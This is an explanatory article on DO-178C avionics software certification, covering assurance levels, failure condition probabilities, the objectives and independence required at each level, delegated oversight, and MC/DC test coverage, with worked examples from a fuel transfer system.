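# Assurance levels in DO-178C avionics software certification, and whether alignment research claims could be graded the same way

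## What is a design assurance level, and what decides it?

A design assurance level is a grade that sets how much evidence a developer must produce before an aviation authority will accept a piece of software on a civil aircraft, from Level A, which requires the most, to Level E, which requires the least. The grade depends on how much harm could follow if the software went wrong. Software that could bring down an airliner is Level A, while software that could at worst interrupt a passenger's film is Level E. The grades are part of DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, a guidance document that manufacturers, regulators and other interested parties wrote together.

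For decades, aviation has required more proof where being wrong would do more harm. The same principle might suit claims in AI alignment research, the study of whether AI systems have the goals and behaviour their makers intend. AI systems now do some of that research themselves, which makes it more urgent to decide how much proof to require.

### Certification and the standing of DO-178C

Before an airline can fly passengers in a new type of aircraft, an authority must certify that the type poses no unacceptable risk of harm. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. The company seeking approval, usually the airframe manufacturer, is called the applicant. According to *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011), the authority first consults the applicant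 and establishes the certification basis, which consists of the regulations that apply and any special conditions. The applicant then proposes a means of compliance, which is a plan for satisfying those requirements.

The FAA certifies only complete aircraft or engines, not software on its own. Rushby explains that this is because many hazards have come from unexpected interactions among systems thought to be separate.

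DO-178 has had four editions. RTCA, the American standards body that publishes them, dates the first to 1981 in *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*, while Rushby gives 1982. DO-178A followed in 1985, DO-178B in 1992 and DO-178C in December 2011. The European body EUROCAE publishes the text of DO-178C as ED-12C. Rushby regards DO-178C as essentially DO-178B with supplements on formal methods (mathematical proof applied to software), object-oriented programming, model-based development and software tool qualification. Much of what people wrote about DO-178B therefore still applies.

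Earlier revisions changed the grades more than the 2011 revision did. The original DO-178 sorted software into critical, essential and non-essential, DO-178A used Levels 1 to 3, and DO-178B introduced the letters. Because old software stays in service for a long time, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) includes a conversion table. According to the table, software that met Level 2 under DO-178A is good enough for Levels B, C and D today, but not for Level A.

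That FAA document, Advisory Circular 20-115D, also gives DO-178C its official standing in the United States. DO-178C is not law, but the FAA recognises it in the circular as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance. An applicant who chooses this route must follow the circular in every respect that applies. The European counterpart, EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), lets an applicant propose an alternative, which must give an equivalent level of software safety and get EASA's approval for the product in question. Companies with established DO-178B processes may keep using them for new software if, among other conditions, the processes have no known deficiencies and the company has used them before on certified software of at least the same level.

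No successor has replaced these documents yet. A June 2026 status report (FAA, 2026) listed a future AC 20-115E, tied to a supplement on commercial off-the-shelf and open-source software that a committee was still writing. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Advisory Circulars (ACs) Open for Comment* listed no draft of AC 20-115E in late 2026.

### Five classes of failure condition

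Choosing a level starts with the aircraft's possible failure conditions, well before anyone writes code. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, the people aboard or others nearby that one or more failures or errors contribute to. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, counts mistakes in requirements, design and implementation as errors. This matters because software doesn't wear out as a pump does, so when it misbehaves, the cause is usually a mistake made during development.

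The circular explains how to comply with section 25.1309 of the US regulations for large (transport category) airplanes. The FAA amended the section in the final rule *System Safety Assessments* (27 August 2024). Three days later it issued revision B of the circular, replacing the 1988 edition. The amendment added a separate "hazardous" class, which European regulators had long used. There are now five classes, each with a matching software level.

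| Failure condition | Effect | Example | Acceptable average probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | Autopilot puts the airplane into a dive too low for recovery | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; crew too burdened to be reliable; or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Autopilot malfunction that overwhelms the crew | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
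| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or extra crew workload; possibly injuries | Loss of fire protection in the cargo hold | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slight extra workload | Loss of the public address system | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | Loss of in-flight entertainment | No requirement | E |

The entertainment, public address and fire protection examples are the FAA's. Losing fire protection does no harm unless a fire also breaks out, but the FAA asks that any single failure that removes the protection meet the criteria for a major condition. The two autopilot malfunctions are illustrations consistent with the FAA's remark that automatic flight systems can produce major, hazardous or catastrophic conditions, depending on what goes wrong.

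The severity of a failure does not depend on whether the law requires the equipment. A transponder, which identifies the aircraft to air traffic control, is compulsory but may have only minor failure conditions, while a failure of an optional automatic flight system can kill everyone aboard.

Applying the boundaries takes some judgment. The FAA defines "multiple fatalities" as two or more, but a hazardous condition may also involve fatal injuries to "a relatively small number" of people. A failure that killed two passengers would fit both descriptions, though it would be unwise for an applicant to argue for the less severe classification.

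### Why the worst failures must be rarer than one in a billion hours

Under Section 25.1309, the worse a failure condition is, the rarer it must be. The regulation sets a qualitative limit for each class. A major condition must be "remote", a hazardous one "extremely remote" and a catastrophic one "extremely improbable". The circular defines these terms by how often a condition is expected to occur in service. A remote condition may occur several times during the total life of a number of airplanes of the type. An extremely remote one may occur a few times in the life of the whole fleet, and an extremely improbable one is not expected to occur at all in that time.

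The table gives the circular's numerical equivalents of these words. Each number is an average per flight hour. Engineers predict how many times the condition will occur over the operating life of all airplanes of the type, then divide by the total hours those airplanes will fly. The FAA treats the figures as orders of magnitude and will accept a calculated value within a factor of three of the hazardous or catastrophic target.

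Rushby gives a derivation of the catastrophic figure. Suppose a type has 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years:

100 × 3,000 × 33 = 9,900,000, or about 10⁷ flight hours.

If no catastrophe is to happen in all that time, the combined rate of every catastrophic failure condition must stay at or below roughly one in 10⁷ hours. Suppose also that each aircraft has 10 systems, and that each system has 10 failure conditions that could be catastrophic. The 100 conditions then share the allowance:

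10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each condition.

According to the FAA, British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that the design of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They therefore set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such causes combined, but no limit for an individual catastrophic condition. Later, because adding up every hazard was impractical, they assumed that an airplane has no more than 100 catastrophic conditions and gave each an equal share of the total, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

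Both derivations use the same guess of 100 conditions, not a count from a particular airplane. Rushby's version also assumes a fleet of 100 aircraft, which is small by present standards. Rushby points out that recent types run to thousands of aircraft, which fly more hours and stay in service longer. If all 100 conditions were exactly at the limit, we would expect one catastrophe over the lifetime of the original fleet, and about 50 for a fleet of 5,000 aircraft flying the same hours each.

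The FAA defends the figure on practical grounds. It has kept the Concorde-era values because, combined with sound design, they have kept airplanes acceptably safe in service. It also denies that they are accident-rate goals. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ does not satisfy the FAA if experience indicates that the condition can occur. In addition to the probability requirement, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, with only narrow exceptions. This rule probably contributes much of the safety, since an engineer can't satisfy it by assuming an optimistic failure rate.

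### From a function to a level

The applicant finds the failure conditions through a functional hazard assessment, a systematic review of each function of the airplane and what happens if it fails. The FAA wants this done early in the design and updated as the design develops. Fuel management, for example, is one of these functions. A large airliner carries fuel in several tanks, and computers control the pumping between them. The engines need a steady supply, and the distribution of the fuel also affects the airplane's balance and the loads on its structure.

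The engineers first ask how the function could fail. It could stop moving fuel, malfunction and send fuel to the wrong tank, or start a transfer when nobody wants one. Rushby notes that malfunction and unintended function are often more serious than simple loss of function.

They then work out the effect of each failure, given the phase of flight and what the crew would know. If transfers stop and a warning appears, the pilots can move fuel by hand, which adds some work. If transfers stop without a warning, an engine can run dry while other tanks still hold plenty of fuel. The FAA expects applicants to consider what happens if the crew acts in time, acts late, or doesn't act at all.

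Something close to the silent case happened to an Airbus A340-600 in February 2005. The summary in the UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB)'s *G-VATL Air Accident Report 4/2007* (2007) traces the event to the master fuel control computer. Some of that computer's outputs failed, and automatic fuel transfer stopped. Data-bus failures in the fuel computers also affected the flight warning system. Two of the four engines ran down for lack of fuel. The pilots transferred some fuel manually but did not see the indications they expected, so the commander diverted to Amsterdam and landed safely on three engines. The aircraft had a second fuel computer, but according to the AAIB's *AAR 4/2007 Airbus 340-642, G-VATL* (2014), its health status may have been lower than the master's, which would have prevented the master from handing over control.

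An assessment team has to consider the worst credible outcome of such a failure. Suppose the same silent loss could starve every engine far from an airport. People would die, so the team would class the failure condition as catastrophic. The target probability would then be 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, no single failure could be allowed to cause the condition, and the function would need Level A. This is an illustration, not Airbus's own classification. According to AC 20-115D, the system safety process assigns the minimum level based on the severity of the failure conditions for a given function. If software can contribute to several conditions, the most severe one sets its level, although designers can sometimes justify a lower level for one component by adding an independent backup or monitor.

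The team must also consider how failures in different systems combine. The FAA warns that failure conditions that are minor or major on their own may be hazardous or catastrophic together, so a team that studies only fuel management could set the level too low.

Two companion documents describe this work. ARP4761 covers methods of safety assessment, and ARP4754 covers the development of aircraft and their systems. The current edition of ARP4754 is *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), published by the engineering standards body SAE International. EUROCAE (2023) publishes the European edition, ED-79B. The FAA circular that recognises ARP4754, *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), is still active and refers to revision A, although under the 2024 safety circular, applicants should use the latest version. In Europe, EASA's *Development Assurance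 Considerations in Product Certification* (2024) uses ED-79B and refers to AMC 20-115D for software.

### From the level to the code

Once a piece of software has its level, the question changes from whether it is safe to whether it is correct. As Rushby describes it, safety engineers refine the aircraft's design through systems and subsystems until they reach components, including software, whose insides they no longer analyse for safety. They write requirements for those components and demand that the implementation be correct.

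DO-178C divides the requirements into two layers. High-level requirements state what the software must do, and low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them directly. Suppose the fuel system must keep each inner tank above a safe minimum. A high-level requirement might be that the software starts transferring fuel from the centre tank whenever an inner tank holds less than 2,000 kilograms. A low-level requirement might be that the software reads the quantity sensor ten times a second and switches on the pump once the reading has stayed under 2,000 kilograms for two seconds.

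Developers must record the links between these layers, a practice called traceability. Each software requirement traces up to the system requirement it serves, and down to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Without these links, a reviewer could easily miss a requirement that nobody implemented or code that does something nobody asked for.

The two-second wait in the example is a derived requirement, meaning that it emerged during software design and doesn't trace directly to the system requirements. Perhaps a programmer added it so that sloshing fuel would not switch the pump on and off. Somebody has to report it to the safety engineers, because only they can tell whether the delay is harmless to the rest of the airplane.

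The figures of 10⁻⁹, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵ apply to failure conditions of the aircraft, and DO-178C sets no corresponding number for software at any level. A developer can meet every Level A objective without measuring how often the code fails. The FAA reasons that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible because nobody can determine all the states it might enter. Applicants therefore rely on planned, systematic efforts to find and correct errors, and the severity of the possible failure determines how rigorous those efforts must be. Rushby calls it a conundrum how more evidence of the software's correctness gives assurance that the aircraft meets its targets for failure rates.

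## What must be shown at each level, and who must check it?

The level of a piece of software determines which objectives its developers must meet. An objective is one thing they have to show, such as that the source code complies with the low-level requirements. DO-178C contains 71 objectives, arranged in ten tables in Annex A. Each row covers one objective and lists the documents that will hold the evidence. The tables have a column for each level from A to D, and a mark in a column means that the objective applies at that level. A filled-in mark means that it applies "with independence", which for most objectives means that nobody may check their own work.

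Annex A fixes what developers must show and leaves them some freedom over how. Rushby calls aircraft software a "quintessential example" of certification by objectives. DO-178C suggests activities for meeting the objectives, but an applicant may propose different ones, subject to the authority's approval (Holloway and Graydon, 2018). *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon's study from a NASA project for the FAA, reconstructs the reasoning behind DO-178C one level at a time.

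The table below counts the objectives in each group, based on Holloway and Graydon's account of what each level adds and the wording of the objectives in *Summary of contributions to DO-178C/ED-12C objectives*, a guide from AdaCore, which sells programming tools.

| Group of objectives | Level E | Level D | Level C | Level B | Level A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Development | 0 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
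| Verification | 0 | 9 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| Configuration management | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Quality assurance | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Certification liaison | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total in DO-178C** | 0 | 26 | 62 | 69 | 71 |
| **Total in DO-178B** | 0 | 28 | 57 | 65 | 66 |

Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit*, an early paper from the same project, gives 63 objectives for Level C, but the individual objectives add up to 62.

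The 2011 revision added five objectives at Level A, four at Level B and five at Level C, and removed two at Level D. Two of the new objectives cover parameter data files, which hold settings that change how a program behaves without changing its code. Another covers machine code that has no counterpart in the source code. The text of DO-178B already implied this last objective, though its tables omitted it, so not all of the increase was new work.

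### What each level adds

At every level, the team first writes five plans, one each for development, verification, configuration management, quality assurance and certification. The certification plan works much like a contract with the authority, since it sets out how the team will comply. Level D has only two planning objectives, which are to define the team's activities and to address any additional considerations, such as whether its software tools need their own approval. Level C adds five more, which include deciding the order of the work and the conditions for moving from one stage to the next, and writing standards for requirements, design and code. Levels B and A add no planning objectives.

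The development objectives cover what the team builds. At Level D, this means the high-level requirements, the architecture (how the software divides into parts and how the parts fit together) and the executable program on the aircraft's computer. The team must also report any derived high-level requirements to the safety engineers. Level C adds the low-level requirements and the source code, and the team must report derived low-level requirements as well. A Level D team also has to write source code, but no Level D objective covers it.

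Verification is by far the largest group of objectives. It covers reviews, analyses, tests, and checks on whether the testing was good enough. It accounts for 25 of the 36 objectives that Level C adds to Level D, and for all of the objectives that Levels B and A add.

Configuration management means tracking versions, changes and known problems so that it is clear which program the evidence describes. Its six objectives apply at every level above E, but the strictness varies. Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle*, a handbook from a company that sells verification tools, explains that the software's level determines which of two control categories each document falls into. Documents in the stricter category need formal problem reports and formal review of every change. The others need little more than clear labels, traceability, safe storage and protection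 against unauthorised changes.

Quality assurance staff audit the process rather than the software. At Level D they check that the team followed its plans and carry out a final review to confirm that the finished product and its records are in order. Level C adds three objectives, partly because the team now has written standards for the auditors to check against.

Certification liaison is the same for Levels D through A. The applicant must communicate with the authority, agree with it on how to show compliance, and then supply the evidence.

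The biggest step is from Level D to Level C, where more than half of all the objectives first apply. Level B adds seven more and Level A adds two. A Level D team mainly shows that its high-level requirements are right and that the finished program meets them. A Level C team must also show that the design and the code are right. Counting objectives is a crude measure of effort, though, because a single objective in Annex A may require an afternoon of review or months of testing. One of the two objectives added at Level A, for example, is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the most demanding of the test coverage measures.

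### One function at four levels

The fuel system described earlier starts a transfer from the centre tank whenever an inner tank holds less than 2,000 kilograms. In practice the safety assessment would give this function one level, but we can imagine the same team building it at each level in turn.

At Level D, the team writes its plans, the high-level requirement and a description of the architecture. Someone checks that the requirement complies with the system requirements, traces to one of them, and is accurate and consistent. The team then tests that the pump starts with 1,900 kilograms in the tank and stays off with 2,100. It also runs robustness tests, which use abnormal inputs, such as a negative quantity from the sensor. Holloway and Graydon include robustness against high-level requirements at Level D, and the level's total of 26 objectives is correct only if this is counted. Rapita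 Systems, however, has robustness testing begin at Level C.

The Level D team must also show that the program is compatible with the aircraft's computer. If the program shares that computer with other software, the team must confirm that the partition between them prevents a fault in one from corrupting the other. The team must show that its tests cover every high-level requirement. It also hands over its configuration and quality assurance records and a summary of how it complied with the certification plan.

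At Level C, the team must write down the low-level requirements, including the two-second wait before the pump starts, and report that derived requirement to the safety engineers. At Level D, the wait might have existed only in the code, and no objective would have required the team to report it.

Reviewers now check each low-level requirement against the high-level one, and the source code against both the low-level requirements and the architecture. They also check that the code follows the team's coding standard and that its algorithms are accurate, especially around discontinuities, which here means at exactly 2,000 kilograms. The high-level requirement must be verifiable. "Start the transfer when fuel is low" would not pass because no test could determine whether the software had done it.

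Level C testers write additional tests for the low-level requirements. One test might hold the reading below the threshold for 1.9 seconds and confirm that the pump stays off. Someone must also review the test procedures and results and explain any discrepancy. The team must then show that its tests ran every statement in the code and exercised the ways the program's parts pass data and control to one another.

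Level B adds seven objectives. Three concern compatibility with the target computer, one each for the high-level requirements, the low-level requirements and the architecture. For the fuel function, the team might have to show that the processor can read the sensor ten times a second while doing its other work. Three more require the low-level requirements, the architecture and the source code to be verifiable. The seventh is decision coverage, which requires tests that make every decision in the code evaluate to both true and false. Independent verification also begins at Level B, so someone other than the programmer who wrote the pump control must confirm that it complies with the low-level requirements.

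At Level A, the team must achieve MC/DC and verify any machine code that it cannot trace to the source code. A compiler, the tool that translates source code into machine code, sometimes adds instructions that have no counterpart in the source, and tests based on the source could easily miss a fault in them. More of the checking must also be independent. Otherwise the team's documents are the same as at Level B, and the two new objectives add no requirements for the pump control itself.

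### What independence means

Independence means different things for verification and quality assurance. Verification is independent when someone other than an item's developer verifies it, or when a tool does the equivalent of that person's work. Quality assurance is independent when its staff can evaluate the work objectively and have the authority to ensure that the team corrects the problems they find.

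According to LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, which summarises the official supporting information for DO-178C, independent verification is meant to stop a single misinterpretation from affecting both the design and the check on it. Suppose the programmer of the fuel system misreads 2,000 kilograms as 2,000 pounds. If the same person writes the test, it will probably contain the same mistake and the program will pass. A second person, working from the requirement, has a good chance of catching the mistake.

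The rule applies to each item separately, so two programmers can verify each other's code even if they report to the same manager. Where independence applies to tests of the low-level requirements, someone other than the author of the code must write them. The programmer may still write the tests of the high-level requirements, on the grounds that developing those requirements is usually more collaborative. LDRA also argues that a properly qualified tool can provide independence without a second person. LDRA sells such tools, but the supporting information does allow this.

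Independence of this kind offers little protection against a bad requirement. If 2,000 kilograms is the wrong threshold, the programmer and the tester will both use it, and their results will agree. Holloway and Graydon make a similar point about DO-178C as a whole. It depends on system requirements that other engineers write, so a team that follows the guidance may correctly implement bad requirements.

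Published counts of the independent objectives differ. One common set of figures is 30 at Level A, 18 at B, 5 at C and 2 at D, while Rapita Systems gives 33, 21, 8 and 5. The higher figures probably include the three certification liaison objectives, which would account for the difference of three at every level.

| Objectives met with independence | Level D | Level C | Level B | Level A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
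| Verification | 0 | 0 | 13 | 25 |
| Quality assurance | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Lower published count** | 2 | 5 | 18 | 30 |
| Certification liaison | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Higher published count** | 5 | 8 | 21 | 33 |

The figure of 13 comes from Holloway and Graydon, who name each verification objective that requires independence at Level B. Adding the five quality assurance objectives gives 18. The figure of 25 for Level A comes from subtracting the same five from 30. The lower counts are probably right, because LDRA's list of the tables that require independence includes quality assurance but not liaison. Independence would also be an odd requirement for liaison, since liaison is the applicant talking to the authority.

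Below Level B, DO-178C requires independence only in quality assurance. At Level C, a programmer may review their own code against the low-level requirements, as long as an independent auditor confirms that the review took place as planned. The number of verification objectives that require independence rises from zero at Level C to 13 at Level B, and nearly doubles at Level A. The total number of objectives changes much less, from 62 at Level C to 69 at Level B and 71 at Level A.

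Umer (2025), in *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*, describes how one company staffs Level A work on flight control software. The team has five to ten software developers, five to ten systems engineers, five to ten people who build simulators and test environments, and three to five people each in testing and analysis, configuration management, quality assurance and certification liaison. Excluding project managers, that makes 27 to 50 people, of whom only about a fifth write the software. The structure is one company's and DO-178C doesn't prescribe it, but it gives an idea of what the separation of duties can look like.

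### Why these objectives belong to these levels

For the most part, nobody has written down why code reviews start at Level C rather than D, or why independent verification starts at B. Holloway and Graydon searched DO-178C and its supporting information for explanations of why a given set of objectives is enough for a given level, and seldom found any. At Level D, for example, three checks on the high-level requirements are supposed to be sufficient: compliance, accuracy with consistency, and traceability. The only justification Holloway and Graydon could write into their reconstruction was that showing these things is sufficient for Level D. DO-178C also doesn't define "accurate".

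The committee that wrote DO-178C tried to produce a full rationale, but its members disagreed. Holloway and Graydon report that the members generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed much less about the reasons, and less still about which objectives belonged to which levels. The grading therefore rests on the collective judgment of experienced engineers rather than on an agreed argument. The list may still be good, but it is hard to tell which parts of it matter.

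The reconstruction does show a pattern in what the upper levels add. Holloway and Graydon separate objectives that bear directly on whether the software is correct from those that bear on how confident we can be in its correctness. Everything Level A adds to Level B concerns confidence. After consulting specialists in DO-178C, they put the low-level requirements in the confidence category too. Holloway gives statement coverage as an example. A program can work perfectly even if its tests never ran some of its statements, but we would have less reason to believe that it does.

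Holloway and Graydon doubt that anyone can judge in the abstract whether the objectives for a level are adequate, because that depends on what a team's requirements, reviews and test results contain. Somebody therefore has to read that evidence and decide whether it is good enough, and two readers may disagree. Applicants report differences between assessors, and Holloway and Graydon suspect that this is partly because the reasons behind the objectives are missing.

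### Oversight by designated engineers

The certification authority typically examines a project in four reviews, covering the plans, the development, the verification and the final package. According to the Rapita Systems handbook, a project generally has to pass each review before moving to the next. The first is usually a desk review of the plans. If the authority finds a gap in them, the team can fix it before building anything.

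The FAA delegates some of this work, as US law allows. For software, it relies heavily on designated engineering representatives, private engineers with FAA authority to examine technical data and find that it complies. Some are independent consultants and others work for the applicant. A large manufacturer can also be authorised as an organisation, with a unit of its own employees acting on the FAA's behalf. Since DO-178C does not require verifiers or auditors to come from another company, the programmer, the tester, the quality auditor and the engineer acting for the FAA may all have the same employer.

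The case for this arrangement is mostly about knowledge and access. For *Design Dimensions for Software Certification*, Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues (2019) interviewed 18 experts about two certification standards, eight of them about DO-178C. One developer said evaluators from outside the industry find it very hard to keep up. Developers often had to teach evaluators about newer methods, such as building and simulating a model of the software before writing code. Evaluators are entitled to see all the evidence, but some companies showed them only small samples of source code, on company premises, and others offered tests of the finished program instead of code. Evaluators visited about three times a year on average, and more often for the most critical software.

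An engineer on the applicant's staff would probably have fewer of these difficulties, because they know the methods, can see the code and are there every day. They can also object to a poor design while it is still easy to change. The interviews support this only indirectly, because Ferreira and colleagues describe the designated representatives as companies or agencies. Their findings therefore show the drawbacks of outside evaluators more clearly than the merits of inside ones.

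The case against is that the engineer must sometimes tell their own employer that the evidence isn't good enough, when saying so will delay a product the employer badly wants to sell. Ferreira and colleagues describe a related problem with Common Criteria, a standard for computer security. Vendors choose and pay the laboratory that evaluates their product, and critics say some pick laboratories with a reputation for being cheap, quick or less thorough. A designated engineer arguably has even more to lose, because a laboratory that disappoints one customer still has others. Ferreira and colleagues also argue that early involvement, despite its benefits, can weaken an evaluator's independence. People who helped shape a design may find it hard to judge it harshly later.

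After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a US congressional investigation concluded that delegation had created conflicts of interest. It documented cases of Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA failing to pass important information to the agency.

The authority still makes the final decision, and one evaluator told Ferreira and colleagues that this puts it in a strong position, because a company that withholds evidence won't get its certificate. But the authority can insist only on evidence it knows to ask for, so the threat of refusing a certificate gives much less protection where the authority depends on the applicant's own engineers to tell it what is important.

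## Why does test coverage get stricter from Level C to Level A?

Nobody can test a large program with every possible input, so a team needs a way to decide when it has tested enough. Under DO-178C it uses coverage, a measure of how much the tests have exercised. The team first checks that it has tests for every requirement. It then runs those tests, records which parts of the code they exercised, and compares this structural coverage with what the software's level requires. Level D requires no structural coverage, Level C requires statement coverage, Level B adds decision coverage, and Level A adds MC/DC.

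### From statements to conditions

Suppose the fuel system should run the pump when the centre tank has fuel in it and at least one of the two inner tanks is low. The code has to evaluate three conditions, each of which is either true or false:

- A: the centre tank has fuel.
- B: the left inner tank is low.
- C: the right inner tank is low.

The pump should run if "A and (B or C)" is true. The whole expression is a decision. Three letters describe each test, so TTF is the test in which A and B are true and C is false.

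Statement coverage means that the tests run every statement at least once. For the code "if A and (B or C), run the pump", one test with A and B true and C false (TTF) is enough, because it makes the pump run. The pump would also run if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", so the test would miss that mistake. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen et al., 2001) quotes the software testing author Glenford Myers, who wrote that statement coverage is "so weak that it is generally considered useless".

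Decision coverage requires tests to make every decision come out both true and false, and to use every entry to and exit from the program. TTF and FTF do this for the pump. But C is false in both, so they provide no evidence that the code handles the right tank correctly.

For MC/DC, each condition must also take both values, and the tests must show that it can change the outcome by itself. The usual way to show this is with two tests that differ only in that condition and have different outcomes:

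- For A, the pump runs in TTF but not in FTF.
- For B, the pump runs in TTF but not in TFF.
- For C, the pump runs in TFT but not in TFF.

That makes four different tests, compared with eight to cover every combination. In general, a decision with n separate conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC and 2ⁿ to cover every combination. With six conditions, the minimums are 7 and 64. With 20, they are 21 and 1,048,576.

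According to Holloway's *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, the published rationale for Levels C and B is only that statement coverage was "deemed satisfactory" for Level C and that decision coverage was enough for the greater hazard at Level B. The rationale for MC/DC, which first appeared in DO-178B, is more detailed. The committee wanted tests of Level A software to explore its logic fully, but considered it impractical to try every combination. As a compromise, it adopted a method that three aircraft programmes had already borrowed from hardware testing, in which engineers show that each term in a logical expression can affect the result.

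Holloway finds the general idea intuitive, since exercising more of the code should give us more confidence that the tests haven't missed an error. But the rationale gives no estimate of how much confidence each step adds.

### Which mistakes get through

The table shows what the pump should do in all eight cases, and what it would do if the programmer made one of three mistakes. Wrong results are in bold.

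| Test (A, B, C) | In the four-test MC/DC set? | Correct: A and (B or C) | Stray "not": A and (B or not C) | C left out: A and B | Misplaced brackets: (A and B) or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | No | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| TTF | Yes | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| TFT | Yes | Runs | **Off** | **Off** | Runs |
| TFF | Yes | Off | **Runs** | Off | Off |
| FTT | No | Off | Off | Off | **Runs** |
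| FTF | Yes | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| FFT | No | Off | Off | Off | **Runs** |
| FFF | No | Off | Off | Off | Off |

With the stray "not", TTF and FTF both give the right result, so a team could achieve decision coverage with those two tests and miss the mistake. MC/DC would expose it, because the team must show that C can change the outcome by itself. C has an effect only when A is true and B is false, so the team must run TFT and TFF, and both fail. A careful Level B team would probably find the mistake too, since the requirement mentions the right tank and somebody should have written a test for it. At Level A, the team can't reach full coverage without running TFT and TFF.

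Leaving C out is harder to detect. The code is now "A and B", and the tests TTF, TFF and FTF achieve MC/DC on it and all pass. Testing every combination of A and B might not help either, because FFF also passes. Structural coverage measures only the code that exists, so it can't reveal that a condition is missing. Only TFT exposes the mistake, and a tester would have to derive it from the requirement.

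The misplaced brackets come from Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*. All four tests in the MC/DC set pass on the incorrect code, and they achieve MC/DC on it too. Yet the mistake is dangerous, because the pump would run whenever the right tank was low, even if the centre tank was empty. Replacing FTF with FFT gives another four-test set that achieves MC/DC on the correct decision and catches the mistake. A tester has no particular reason to prefer either set, so finding the error is partly luck.

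Hayhurst and Veerhusen found that MC/DC is better at catching a single wrong operator or variable. Suppose the requirement is "A and B" but the programmer writes "A and C". Eight three-test sets achieve MC/DC for the requirement, and six of them produce a wrong result. A seventh produces the right results but doesn't achieve MC/DC on the code, which alerts the team. The remaining set misses the mistake because B and C have the same value in every test.

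### Why the tests come from the requirements

Testers have to write their tests from the requirements, even though they measure structural coverage on the code. The official supporting information distinguishes this from structural testing, in which testers write tests from the code and which does not meet the coverage objectives. Hayhurst and colleagues quote the reasons for this. Tests based on the code can't reveal that a programmer forgot to implement a requirement, as with the missing C. A tester who starts from the code may also assume its output is correct.

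Measuring code coverage is useful even when tests are based on the requirements, because programmers can implement the same requirement in different ways. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of software that monitors a stop light. One programmer might check whether the red light is on, while another might check that neither the green nor the yellow light is on. The second version needs more tests, but someone writing tests from the requirement doesn't know which version to expect.

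When the tests leave some code unexercised, the team has to find out why. There are four usual explanations:

- A test is missing, so the team writes one from the requirement.
- A requirement is missing or too vague, so the team corrects it and tests the result.
- The code is dead, meaning that it serves no requirement and can't run, so the team removes it.
- The code is deactivated, meaning that it is there deliberately but this aircraft doesn't use it, so the team must show that it can't run by accident.

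Rushby identifies three purposes that MC/DC can serve. The obvious one is thorough testing. It also forces a team to write detailed requirements, because tests based on vague requirements will rarely exercise every branch and condition in the code. Finally, it reveals unreachable code, which matters because code that seems unreachable may run in a situation the requirements did not anticipate. Rushby warns that a replacement for MC/DC might test the program just as thoroughly but fail to serve the other two purposes. This is a real risk because DO-178C lets applicants propose alternative methods but mostly doesn't explain what its objectives are for.

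In a preliminary attempt to reconstruct the argument behind DO-178C, Holloway found three claims about coverage:

1. Requirements coverage analysis confirms that the requirements-based tests satisfy DO-178C's criteria.
2. Structural coverage analysis confirms whether those tests covered the code to the extent that its level requires.
3. Structural coverage analysis identifies unintended functions in the software.

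The second claim is modest, since it leaves open whether the required extent is enough. The third is too strong if taken literally. Coverage analysis can find an unintended function in code that no test reached, but the misplaced brackets also create an unintended function (running the pump with an empty centre tank) in code that the tests have fully covered.

### Connections between components, and the compiled program

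MC/DC concerns individual decisions, but software can also fail because its components don't work together. Levels C, B and A therefore share an objective on data coupling and control coupling. Data coupling is the way components depend on each other's data, and control coupling is the way one component affects whether or when another runs.

In the fuel system, for example, one component might read the sensors while another turns the pump on and off. If the first supplies kilograms and the second is written to use pounds, the fault is in the data coupling. If the second runs before the new readings arrive, the fault is in the control coupling. Either fault could exist even if each component achieved full MC/DC when tested separately. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) advises that the two analyses have different purposes and that a team needs both.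 Both analyses also depend on good design work, such as specifying what passes between components.

Level A also requires engineers to check machine code that can't be traced to the source code. LDRA points out that compilers can reorder a program's operations as well as add instructions. For example, a compiler might add a check that the program is not reading past the end of a list, with separate instructions to run if it is. A team could achieve full MC/DC on the source code without ever running those instructions. Engineers therefore compare the source code with the compiler's output and separately verify anything extra.

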